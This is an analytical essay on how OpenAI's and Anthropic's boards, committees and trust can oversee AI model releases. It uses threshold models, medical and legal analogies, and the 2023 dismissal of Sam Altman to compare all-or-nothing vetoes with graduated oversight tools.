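# All-or-nothing veto powers and graduated oversight of frontier AI developers

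## Who oversees frontier AI developers and what they may do

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. An overseer is any person or body entitled to check the company's decisions. Some overseers are part of the company's legal structure, such as a board of directors, a board committee, or a trust that picks the directors. Others are public authorities, whose powers come from statute or from agreements the company has signed.

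A board of directors ordinarily oversees a corporation. The board selects and oversees the leadership team, above all the chief executive, and the executives hire and manage everyone else, as Anthropic explained in 2023 when it announced a different governance structure for itself. Stockholders elect the directors, can remove them and can sue them for breach of duty. Only stockholders have these rights, which pushes directors toward the stockholders' financial interests. A board committee is a smaller group of directors that handles one subject for the full board, such as audit, pay or safety.

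Two legal devices, the public benefit corporation and the mission trust, weaken that push. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Its directors can put safety ahead of revenue, but the public cannot remove a director who does the opposite. A mission trust is meant to supply some of that accountability. Its trustees hold special shares that let them choose directors, and they must use that right to further a purpose rather than to serve named beneficiaries, as the trustees of an ordinary trust do. The best-known example in AI is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). In January 2026 Anthropic described the trust's job as selecting board members and advising the board and the company's leadership. OpenAI uses a different structure to similar effect, in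 which a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company that sells ChatGPT.

One argument is that these overseers leave their drastic powers, such as dismissing the chief executive or blocking a model release, unused because the consequences would be too serious. They therefore also need smaller powers that they can use on smaller problems.

The argument depends on the difference between all-or-nothing powers and graduated tools. An overseer can use an all-or-nothing power only fully or not at all, whatever the size of the problem. A veto is the power to stop a decision, here mainly the release of an AI model. Graduated tools are measures short of a veto or a dismissal that the overseer can match to the size of the problem. Suppose tests show that a new model gives somewhat too much help with one kind of cyberattack. An overseer with only a veto must either stop the whole release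 or let it go ahead with the flaw. With graduated tools, the overseer could instead delay the release for three weeks, allow it for a limited group of customers first, or order the company to correct the flaw.

The line between a veto and a graduated power can blur, because a delay that lasts until the company meets some condition becomes a veto if the company never meets it. A power is graduated if the overseer may choose how much to restrict the company.

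Oversight powers also differ in whether they let the overseer appoint or remove the people who make decisions, or approve or block the decisions themselves. OpenAI's board used its power over people in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. This kind of power affects everything the appointees do, including matters that no document foresaw, but it is slow to change any single decision. If an overseer objects to a release but can only appoint and remove directors, it has to find new directors and wait for them to instruct or replace the management, and the release may have happened long before then.

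### The powers on paper in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both recently restructured. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change. California's supervises charitable assets in the state, and Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Each obtained commitments in return for not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed with the nonprofit, sets out the California terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar terms in less detail.

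Anthropic became a publicly traded company on November 19, 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus the company filed that October, describes the classes of stock that divide control after the offering. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who helped design the trust, is still the best account of its inner workings.

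| Holder | Formal power | Acts on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI nonprofit's board | Appoints and removes the company's directors | People | California Attorney General, paragraph 2 |
| OpenAI nonprofit | Must approve changes to the company's mission, sales of material assets and most new voting stock | Corporate structure | California Attorney General, paragraph 7 |
| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the nonprofit's board | "Effective approval right" over company actions on safety and security | Decisions | California Attorney General, paragraph 9 |
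| SSC | Can require mitigation, up to halting a release | Decisions | California Attorney General, paragraph 11; Delaware Department of Justice |
| LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors | People | Anthropic, S-1 |
| LTBT | Receives advance notice of certain major actions | Information | Anthropic, 2023; Morley and colleagues |
| LTBT | Advises the board and leadership | Advice only | Anthropic, January 2026 |
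| Anthropic's co-founders | Cast 50.1% of votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors | People | Anthropic, S-1 |
| Anthropic's stockholders | Can amend the trust without the trustees' consent, by a large supermajority (2023 terms) | The trust itself | Morley and colleagues |

### OpenAI: a committee with a range of powers

Under the memorandum, the nonprofit's board cannot directly dismiss the company's chief executive, but it can replace the directors, who can. Its consent rights cover the company's constitution but not model releases. The SSC, a committee that OpenAI made independent of management in 2024, oversees releases. At that time, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leadership was to brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee, along with the full board,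 could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. This power was close to a suspensive veto, which can delay a decision for a limited time but not block it permanently, except that the 2024 text set no time limit.

Paragraph 9 of the memorandum goes further. It keeps the SSC inside the nonprofit and provides for a contract that gives it "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice", over the company's actions on safety and security. This could mean that each release needs the committee's approval, or only that the committee can block a release if it chooses to review it, so it is hard to tell how much the right adds. The contract should settle the point, and OpenAI has to give the attorney general a copy, but the memorandum does not require anyone to publish it. Delaware's list of terms does not include the approval right.

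OpenAI's internal procedure fits the weaker reading better. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how the company releases models under its Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities. A group of staff assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and the SSC can step in.

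Paragraph 11 is clearer, and it matters more for the argument about drastic powers. It lets the SSC order steps to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Delaware's terms are almost word for word the same. Neither document lists the measures short of a halt, but anything that reduces risk would seem to qualify, such as an extra safeguard, another round of tests or a narrower release. On paper, then, the SSC already has a graduated power. Any argument that OpenAI's overseers lack smaller tools has to rest on how the committee has used its authority.

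Under paragraph 8, SSC members and the company's directors may consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security, not the financial interests of stockholders. Formally, then, lost revenue is not a reason to avoid saying no. But a member who believes the mission needs OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful rivals can still count a delay as harm to the mission.

The other term concerns independence. The chair of the SSC, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board. He attends the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the information its directors regularly get. The memorandum required at least one more such director within a year. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the LTBT's first trustees, joined in September 2026 as a director of the nonprofit and a non-voting observer at the company. Many of the other directors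 serve on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thought the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals but said of the overlapping directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

The nonprofit must also notify California's attorney general before any material change to the SSC's authority, but the attorney general has no express veto over the change. The memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing, and a San Francisco court hears disputes under it.

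### Anthropic: a trust that chooses directors

The LTBT's powers almost all concern who sits on Anthropic's board. In 2023 it could elect one of five directors, and its share was due to rise to a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, reports from the company's certificate of incorporation that the trust had four of seven seats by October 2026. In April the trust filled one of them with Vas Narasimhan, whom Anthropic introduced as the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic picked the first trustees. Trustees hold no equity in the company, serve one-year terms, and choose their successors after consulting it.

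The trust's right to elect a majority of the board gives it less control while one of its seats is empty. A director it had elected resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not named a replacement by October, which left three directors it had chosen and three others. Under the certificate then in force, as loops notes, the chief executive would normally break a tie.

Accounts differ on whether the trust can also block decisions, but the available evidence better supports a right to advance notice without a veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, described a trust with authority to block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Anthropic's announcement and the lawyers' account both mention only a right to advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company.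 As loops reads the certificate, its examples of such actions include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Notice would presumably give the trust time to act through its directors. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The trust agreement was still private in early October, so it could contain a blocking right that the other texts omit.

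The trust also has some softer means of influence. Morley and colleagues report that trustees may request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, although the company can withhold some information, such as confidential customer information. Anthropic (2026) calls the trust a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. The company's first Public Benefit Report ends with a commentary from the trustees, and Anthropic (2026) plans to publish a report every year. If the trustees chose to write a critical commentary, it would be a mild form of graduated oversight.

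It is less clear who at Anthropic has the last word on releasing a dangerous model. In 2023 the company expected its board to make "the decisions of consequence". Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions. The board does have a safety and risk committee. According to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the committee's members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both appear to hold seats elected by the trust.

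Under what Anthropic called "failsafe" provisions in the trust's 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without asking the trustees. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained seats. These terms predate the public offering and may have changed with it. If they survive, and if the founders' special share counts in such a vote, outside investors could not form a supermajority without the founders, who hold 50.1%.

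The offering also gave employees a role in the structure, through a class of stock that carries a vote only on certain matters. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report, one of these matters concerns a "designated" seat among the trust's four directors. If the trust nominates someone to that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the matter to a vote of the employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee, as KSL reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says more broadly that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The mechanism that 凤凰网 describes covers only one director, but the trust has a majority of only one seat on the board, four to three.

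## Why a costly power has a high threshold for use

An overseer with a drastic power still has to decide when to use it. The argument that such powers go unused rests on four premises about that decision:

1. Using the power costs a large, fixed amount, whatever the size of the fault.
2. Most faults are moderate or uncertain.
3. Overseers act only when the harm they expect to avert exceeds the cost of acting.
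4. The developer knows this.

If all four conditions hold, there is a range of faults that the overseer sees but does not act on, and the developer can rely on the overseer not acting. The top of this range is the threshold for use, which is the probability of serious harm above which an overseer prefers to use a power.

Doctors choose in a similar way when they are unsure of a diagnosis. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that they may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. They want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy to a patient with a suspicious lung lesion.

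### A worked example

Suppose a new model might cause harm of 100, in whatever unit the overseer uses to compare losses. A veto would avert all of the harm but cause a certain loss of 30. If the probability of the harm is p, doing nothing has an expected loss of 100p, so an overseer with only a veto uses it when p is above 0.30. A developer can therefore release a model that has a one-in-four chance of causing the harm.

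Now give the overseer a second tool, a required fix, which is an order to correct a named defect. It costs 3 and averts 60% of the harm. Each option has a total expected loss, made up of the cost of acting and the expected harm that remains:

- doing nothing: 100p
- ordering the fix: 3 + 40p
- vetoing the release: 30

The fix is better than doing nothing once p is above 0.05, and the veto is better than the fix only once p is above 0.675.

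The overseer now responds to more faults. At a probability of 0.2, it used to do nothing, and the expected harm was 20. The fix reduces the expected harm to 8 and costs 3.

But the fix also replaces the veto wherever the probability lies between 0.30 and 0.675. At 0.5, an overseer with only a veto would use it, for a total loss of 30 and no harm. An overseer with both tools would order the fix, which lowers the total loss to 23, of which 20 is expected harm. Whether this is an improvement depends on who bore the loss of 30 and whether anyone outside the company should care about it.

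The same pattern appears in medicine, where the middle option is a diagnostic test. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, describe a South African study that gave clinicians hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. For stable hospital patients, the clinicians' choices implied that they would start treatment when the probability of tuberculosis was above about 80%. When a test is available, the calculated thresholds are about 8% for testing and 97% for treating without a test. The test brings many more patients into care, and some patients whom doctors would have treated at once are tested first.

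A smaller tool must cost little relative to the harm it averts, not just less than the veto. If the fix in the example cost 20 and still averted only 60% of the harm, it would not be the best choice at any probability. Doing nothing would be best up to 0.30, and the veto would be best above that.

The example so far concerns a serious fault that may not be real, but a fault can also be moderate and certain. If the harm is 25, a veto that costs 30 is never worth using, even when the overseer has proof of the fault. The fix is worth ordering once the probability of the fault is above 0.20. Smaller tools help most clearly in this case because the overseer would not use the veto anyway.

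How much graduated powers help overall depends on how many faults fall between trivial and catastrophic. The argument assumes that most do, which is an empirical claim that no model can settle. If nearly all faults were either trivial or plainly catastrophic, an overseer with only a veto would do almost as well as one with both tools. Even the overseer with both tools rightly does nothing about faults below 0.05, so not every unchecked fault is a failure of oversight. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, found a similar result for legal penalties, where the best scheme leaves a range of very minor acts legal.

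These figures treat the risk of a fault as fixed, but a developer that knows the thresholds can choose how much risk to take. Suppose it takes as much as it can without provoking a veto. If the overseer has only a veto, the developer stops just short of 0.30, and the expected harm is almost 30. If the overseer has both tools, the developer can go almost to 0.675 and accept the fix, which leaves expected harm of almost 27, or almost 30 with the fix's cost of 3 included. The smaller tool then barely lowers the total, unless the developer dislikes the fix enough to take less risk to avoid it. A developer might also stay well below either threshold because it is unsure where they lie, or because it is bargaining with an overseer that could still use the veto.

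### Higher stakes

The harms that people fear from frontier AI could be far more than three times the cost of a veto. If the harm rises from 100 to 10,000 and everything else stays the same, the veto-only threshold falls from 0.30 to 0.003. An overseer who followed the model would then stop a release over a risk of 0.004. A fix would still be useful for risks between 0.0005 and 0.003, but it would be odd to call the veto too costly to use.

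High stakes alone therefore defeat the argument. Anyone who thinks both that AI could do enormous harm and that overseers will hardly ever act has to explain what else would stop the overseers from acting. Acting might harm their own interests, which would discourage them however large the public harm was. Or they might doubt the evidence that the harm is even 0.3% likely.

Such doubt can be reasonable. Suppose one model in 10,000 has the fault, and a safety test flags 90% of faulty models but also 5% of sound ones. Because sound models are far more common, the probability that a flagged model is faulty is only about 0.0018. That is below the veto threshold of 0.003, so an overseer with only a veto would not block the model. But it is above the 0.0005 threshold for ordering the fix, so an overseer with both tools would order it. The argument for smaller tools holds here even at high stakes,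 because the evidence is weak.

The argument could also hold if the cost of a veto grew with the harm. Suppose a delay would give the lead to a less careful rival, whose own model might do just as much damage. The veto might then cost 3,000 instead of 30, and the threshold would be back at 0.30. This is coherent, but it means dropping the assumption that the cost is fixed, and the argument then depends on a guess about what rivals would do.

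### Three kinds of cost

The 30 in the example lumps together costs that call for different remedies.

Stopping a release can harm the overseer's own mission. It delays whatever good the model would have done, and it may drive away staff or help a rival. Even the members of OpenAI's SSC, who must disregard stockholders' losses, may consider these harms. An overseer that holds back because of them is doing its job. If requiring a fix would achieve most of the benefit of stopping the release with a tenth of the harm, the overseer should have the power to require one.

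The private cost of stopping a release falls on the overseers themselves. It includes a great deal of work, a quarrel with executives they must keep working with, public blame if they turn out to be wrong, and perhaps the loss of a seat. Directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards presumably have more to fear than those who sit only on the nonprofit's. The public gains nothing when an overseer avoids private costs, so to the extent that they raise the threshold, it is too high.

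To bring the threshold back up to 0.30 when the harm is 10,000, the private cost of a veto would have to count for 2,970, about a hundred times the cost to the mission. That seems absurd for a conscientious overseer, but less so for one who gives other people's losses a hundredth of the weight of its own, since a private cost of about 30 would then be enough. The last row of this table adds a private cost of 2,970 to the veto and 30 to the fix.

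| Harm | Private cost | With only a veto: veto above | With both tools: fix above | With both tools: veto above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | None | Never | 0.20 | Never |
| 100 | None | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.675 |
| 10,000 | None | 0.003 | 0.0005 | 0.00675 |
| 10,000 | 2,970 for a veto, 30 for a fix | 0.30 | 0.0055 | 0.74 |

Private costs make the smaller tool more valuable in some cases and more dangerous in others. At a probability of 0.1, the overseer in the last row does nothing if it has only a veto, and the expected harm is 1,000. With both tools it orders the fix, and the loss, leaving aside its private costs, falls to 403. At 0.5, an overseer with only a veto would accept the private cost and use the veto, and the mission would lose 30. With both tools it orders the fix instead, and the loss rises to 2,003. Replacing the veto with the fix reduced the total loss in the original example,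 but here the overseer avoids a private cost by leaving everyone else with a larger loss. If private costs are the main reason overseers hold back, reducing the private cost of using the veto may do more good than adding a milder option. Secure terms of office would help with that, and rules that remove the choice might too.

The cost of error arises only when the overseer acts on a fault that turns out not to be real. Part of it is private embarrassment, and part is harm to the overseer's mission, because an overseer that has stopped a harmless model will find it harder to persuade anyone the next time. If a mistaken veto costs an extra 40 beyond the usual 30, the threshold in the original example rises from 0.30 to 0.50. Better tests reduce this cost, as do easily reversed measures such as a short delay for more testing.

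De Rooij and colleagues report that treating suspected tuberculosis is justified at about a 2% to 3% chance of disease when researchers compare the deaths and illness from treating with those from not treating. Most physicians say they would not treat below a 20% to 50% chance. One likely reason is that they give more weight to a death their treatment causes than to one they fail to prevent. Overseers may well weigh harms the same way, since everyone can see who blocked a release, while the harm from a release has many possible causes.

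The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In a study of 28 health workers in Rwanda, including regret and cost in the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% that the participants themselves named. In a larger study in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, including regret and cost did not raise the threshold. In the South African study, the clinicians' threshold fell to almost zero for unstable patients with possible tuberculous meningitis, so people can act on slight evidence when the danger is grave and immediate.

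### What law and economics adds

Economists and lawyers have long studied a related problem, how to choose legal penalties. Three of their ideas are relevant to this argument, though none applies fully.

*The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974, first published in 1970) considers why a state should not punish every offence as heavily as it can. As a first approximation, offenders respond to the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it, so a fine of $1,000 with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters as much as a certain fine of $100. Raising the fine costs the state less than catching more people. But offenders also choose how serious an offence to commit. If the state executes people for a minor assault as well as for murder, an attacker has nothing more to lose by killing. A thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Marginal deterrence, the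 extra discouragement that a larger offence carries over a smaller one, therefore requires expected penalties that rise with the seriousness of the offence.

Stigler warned against drastic penalties for small offences, whereas the argument about overseers predicts that they will leave small faults alone. An overseer with one drastic power might try to avoid this by using it on small faults too, but by Stigler's reasoning that would weaken the deterrent against large ones. His reasoning applies well to dismissal, because a chief executive who expects to lose the job over a minor concealment may as well conceal something major. It applies less well to a veto, which is not mainly a punishment and prevents harm from the model it stops whether the fault was small or large.

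Stigler also thought that an enforcement agency needs incentives as well as a mandate, which supports taking private costs seriously. But part of his worry was that agencies would ignore the costs they impose on the people they regulate, and so enforce too much. A public authority might do this, but a board committee is less likely to, because its members hear about the developer's costs at every meeting.

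Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, argued that fines often fail to deter corporations partly because of what he called the deterrence trap. A company cannot pay more than it has, so its wealth limits how much a fine can deter it. For example, if a company worth $10 million could gain $1 million from a crime with an 8% chance of detection, only a fine of $12.5 million would cancel out the expected gain, and the company could not pay it. This trap hardly applies to a veto or a dismissal, because the force of these powers does not depend on what the developer can afford.

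Coffee's account of overspill and nullification comes much closer. A heavy fine spills over onto stockholders, creditors, workers and customers, most of whom did nothing wrong. Judges and prosecutors see this and nullify the penalty by declining to impose it. When American makers of electrical equipment conspired to fix prices in the 1950s, the average corporate fine was $16,550. Between 1967 and 1970 the maximum antitrust fine was only $50,000 per count, and the Justice Department recommended the maximum in less than a third of the cases it won. Coffee also described how a company could warn politicians and unions that a fine would close local plants, and leave them to pressure the court.

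He proposed an equity fine, in which the company issues new shares to a fund for crime victims. Stockholders bear the whole loss, workers and customers are much safer, and the fine can be larger than any the company could pay in cash. This suggests an alternative to giving overseers smaller tools. If a drastic power goes unused because it hurts bystanders, one can redesign it to hurt fewer of them. For instance, an overseer might stop a new model while leaving the developer's existing products on sale.

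More recent figures suggest that Coffee was right about official reluctance. Atkinson (2023), in *Corporate Liability, Collateral Consequences, and Capital Structure*, found that at least 96% of US federal penalties, by value, came from bodies whose rules allow reductions to spare third parties. In criminal cases from 2002 to 2020, courts reduced fines on these grounds for 54.2% of financially distressed companies and 20.6% of solvent ones. Many of the reductions look unnecessary. The chipmaker Hynix, which pleaded guilty to price fixing in 2005, faced a fine of between $268 million and $537 million under the sentencing guidelines. It paid $185 million over five years without interest because the Justice Department accepted that more would endanger the company, although Hynix had assets of $7.8 billion and liabilities of $3.7 billion. Overseers of AI developers could similarly overestimate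 the harm that acting would cause, especially if their information comes from the developer.

These cases also complicate the argument in another way. A fine is about as graduated as a sanction can be, since officials can set it at almost any amount. They were still reluctant, and the flexibility let them act on that reluctance without dropping the case. National pride can add to a government's reluctance. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *When “Good” Corporate Governance Creates Incentives for Bad Behavior*, Atkinson gives it as a reason a state may go easy on a company like Boeing or Volkswagen, and a leading AI developer could benefit from it too.

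*Mandatory Equity Issuances as a First-Best Solution to Punishing Corporate Misconduct* (Atkinson, 2024) models a company that, like the developer here, anticipates how the enforcer will decide. The company first chooses how much to borrow and then how much harm to do. A prosecutor sees the harm and sets a fine, wanting neither to let the company off lightly nor to cause a bankruptcy that would hurt others. The company prefers to borrow the money for the fine, so a larger fine makes bankruptcy more likely. Knowing this, the company takes on debt in advance, does harm, and receives a fine smaller than the harm. If the prosecutor could commit beforehand to a fine equal to the harm, the company would do no harm.

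Debt matters in this model because it raises the cost of punishing the company. An AI developer could also raise that cost by promising a new AI model to large customers by a certain date, or by building its other products on it, before the overseer has reviewed the release. The developer would then partly control the cost of a veto, leaving the overseer in a worse position than the premise of a fixed cost implies.

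The closest match to the argument comes from the study of criminal trials. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, showed that heavier penalties make convictions less likely when courts convict only if they have no reasonable doubt. In terms of the threshold model, a heavier penalty makes a wrongful conviction more harmful, so jurors want more proof. Imposing the maximum penalty for every crime may therefore encourage crime. Earlier economists had found rare but very heavy penalties attractive because they assumed that a state could set the size of a penalty and the chance of conviction separately.

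Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018), in *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, tested whether juries convict less often when the punishment is harsher, using records from 1772 to 1871 from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. England abolished the death penalty for one offence after another over that period, so they could compare offences that still carried it with offences that no longer did. According to the American Economic Association's *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018), abolition raised the chance of conviction by 22 percentage points, and the change lasted. A smaller rise of about 5 points followed when the American Revolution stopped Britain from shipping convicts to its colonies there. The evidence for this second effect is weaker because it only compares the years before and after the change.

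The jurors had no money or career at stake, so their reluctance cannot have come from the personal risks a director faces. The severity of the consequence was enough to make them hesitate. This suggests that making overseers independent would not remove all of their reluctance to use a veto. It is the best support the three ideas give for smaller tools. But an overseer does not necessarily need a tool for every size of fault. Rasmusen (1995), in *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm*, showed that when false convictions are costly, the best penalty sometimes jumps as the harm grows instead of rising smoothly.

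A juror must also meet a standard of proof that does not bind an AI overseer. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free so that fewer innocent people are convicted. The overseer of a possibly dangerous model has much less reason to accept that trade. For example, if the harm is 10,000 and there are no private costs, an overseer who insisted on being 90% sure before stopping a release would be requiring 300 times the probability at which the veto becomes worthwhile.

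## Dismissing a chief executive

Boards of ordinary companies can also dismiss a chief executive, and their long record shows that they seldom do so openly. In The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011), the finance professor Lucian Taylor put the rate at about 2% of Fortune 500 chief executives a year and said nobody had a benchmark for judging whether that was too low. The rate might be low because boards think the drawbacks of dismissal are too great, or because most chief executives do well enough to stay.

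Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, modeled a board that is unsure how able its chief executive is and learns over time. Replacing the executive is costly, so the board does it only if it expects the gain from a successor to exceed the cost. Taylor estimated the cost that would explain the observed rate of dismissals and found that the average board behaves as if replacing its chief executive costs stockholders at least $200 million.

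Most of that sum reflects entrenchment, not a real cost to stockholders such as severance pay. Entrenchment keeps in office executives whom the stockholders would rather see fired, and it is close to the private cost in the threshold model. Taylor estimated that removing entrenchment would raise stockholder value by 3%, all else being equal. He warned that all else might not be equal, because stockholders may accept a friendly board to attract a talented executive.

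The estimate depends on how many departures count as dismissals, and the usual counts are probably too low. Companies do not have to say why a chief executive left, and both sides usually prefer the departure to look voluntary. Researchers have to guess the reason from press reports, timing and age, and tend to class anyone near retirement age as retired.

Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, estimated how many departures would not have happened if the company had done well. They used 2,727 departures from 2,977 American companies between 1993 and 2011, and measured performance by stock returns relative to the industry. In the best-performing tenth of cases, about 7.7% of chief executives left each year. Jenter and Lewellen assumed that these departures would have happened regardless of performance. In the worst tenth, 18.7% left. Dividing the extra 11 percentage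 points by the 92.3% who would otherwise have stayed gives a rate of about 12% a year for departures caused by poor performance.

Across all companies the rate was 4.4% a year, or 38% of all departures. A second method, which allows for some such departures even among the best performers, gave 6.4% a year, or 55%. The usual method of classifying departures puts the rate of forced ones at only about 3% a year in the same data. Even departures classified as voluntary were twice as common at the worst performers as at the best.

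Some of these executives presumably left voluntarily, so the true rate of dismissal is uncertain. But if boards forced many of them out, boards are less reluctant to dismiss than Taylor's $200 million figure implies. It would also mean that boards use milder forms of dismissal, such as telling a chief executive privately that it is time to go, agreeing on a date and finding a successor first. Jenter and Lewellen also found that departures linked to performance rose sharply around corporate misconduct and campaigns by activist investors, so outside pressure may make boards more willing to dismiss.

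These findings provide little evidence about firing a chief executive whose company is thriving. In Jenter and Lewellen's sample, 82% of forced departures were more likely than not the result of poor performance. An overseer concerned with AI safety may want to remove someone who is making investors and staff rich, and those investors and staff will then have good reason to resist.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

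In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the commercial company directly and could dismiss its chief executive, whereas today it has to act through the company's directors. The 2023 board's six members were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) gives a detailed chronology of what followed.

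At noon on November 17, all the other directors except Brockman told Altman on a video call that he had been removed as chief executive and as a director. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the commercial company, had learned of the decision only minutes before the announcement.

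Microsoft publicly backed Murati that day, but it and other investors privately pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that letting the company die could not be their duty. One of them replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. On November 19 the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that it stood by its decision to dismiss Altman. Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team.

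The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal. The board reinstated Altman on November 22, five days after firing him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed to serve with two new directors. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

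### What the directors knew

Much of the evidence about the board's reasons comes from the trial of *Musk v. Altman* in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) recounts how Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival, accused the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying its nonprofit mission. The jury found against Musk on May 18 but did not decide whether the board was right to fire Altman. The witnesses testified under oath, but Musk's lawyers had an interest in presenting Altman as untrustworthy.

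In video testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley described "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior managers. She spoke of "repeated crisis events" and said the directors doubted they could trust what he told them. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He had also put them in a 52-page memo to the board that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Altman told the court that he was not aware of what these witnesses had said but disagreed with their assessments.

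Murati made the most specific allegation about safety. According to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026), she testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. She also complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

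False statements to the board matter more when the directors have no other way to check the company's work. Toner testified that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry". Lopatto (2026), reporting on the trial, took this to mean that there is no clear-cut way to test for safety. Toner said that the methods of OpenAI's safety board had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. The directors sometimes lacked far more basic information. According to Fried and Reiter, they learned that OpenAI had released ChatGPT only after the release.

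These accounts describe worries that built up over a long time, but they mention no formal warning, outside investigation or other measure short of dismissal. It is unclear whether the board tried any such measure. It controlled the whole company, so it had the authority to take one. For example, it could have ordered the safety board to report to it directly instead of through Altman, or suspended him while lawyers investigated.

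The directors may have had reasons not to use smaller measures. Many of these depend on honest reports from the person they are meant to restrain, and a warning would have given Altman time to rally support. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, thought dismissal could be proper in such a case. He told the court that if Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely said that none was required, a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. On that view the board had to respond, but this does not show that it had to fire him at once.

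### Why the dismissal failed

The directors wanted honest information and a chief executive who accepted oversight, and they nearly lost the company trying to get them. They already had less drastic powers than dismissal, so a longer list of such powers would not have changed what they were able to do. This counts against the explanation that dismissal was too drastic and that they should have used something smaller, as the argument about drastic powers recommends. The case also conflicts with that argument's prediction that an overseer will leave a drastic power unused, since this board used it.

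The case supports the argument better as a prediction about later boards, which have seen the harm a dismissal can do. Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's current directors will act as their predecessors did, at least in the short run. They point out that the directors are different people, and that holding OpenAI back would do less good now that rivals have caught up. Key engineers could also take an abandoned project elsewhere, the only one of these reasons that draws on what happened after the board acted in 2023.

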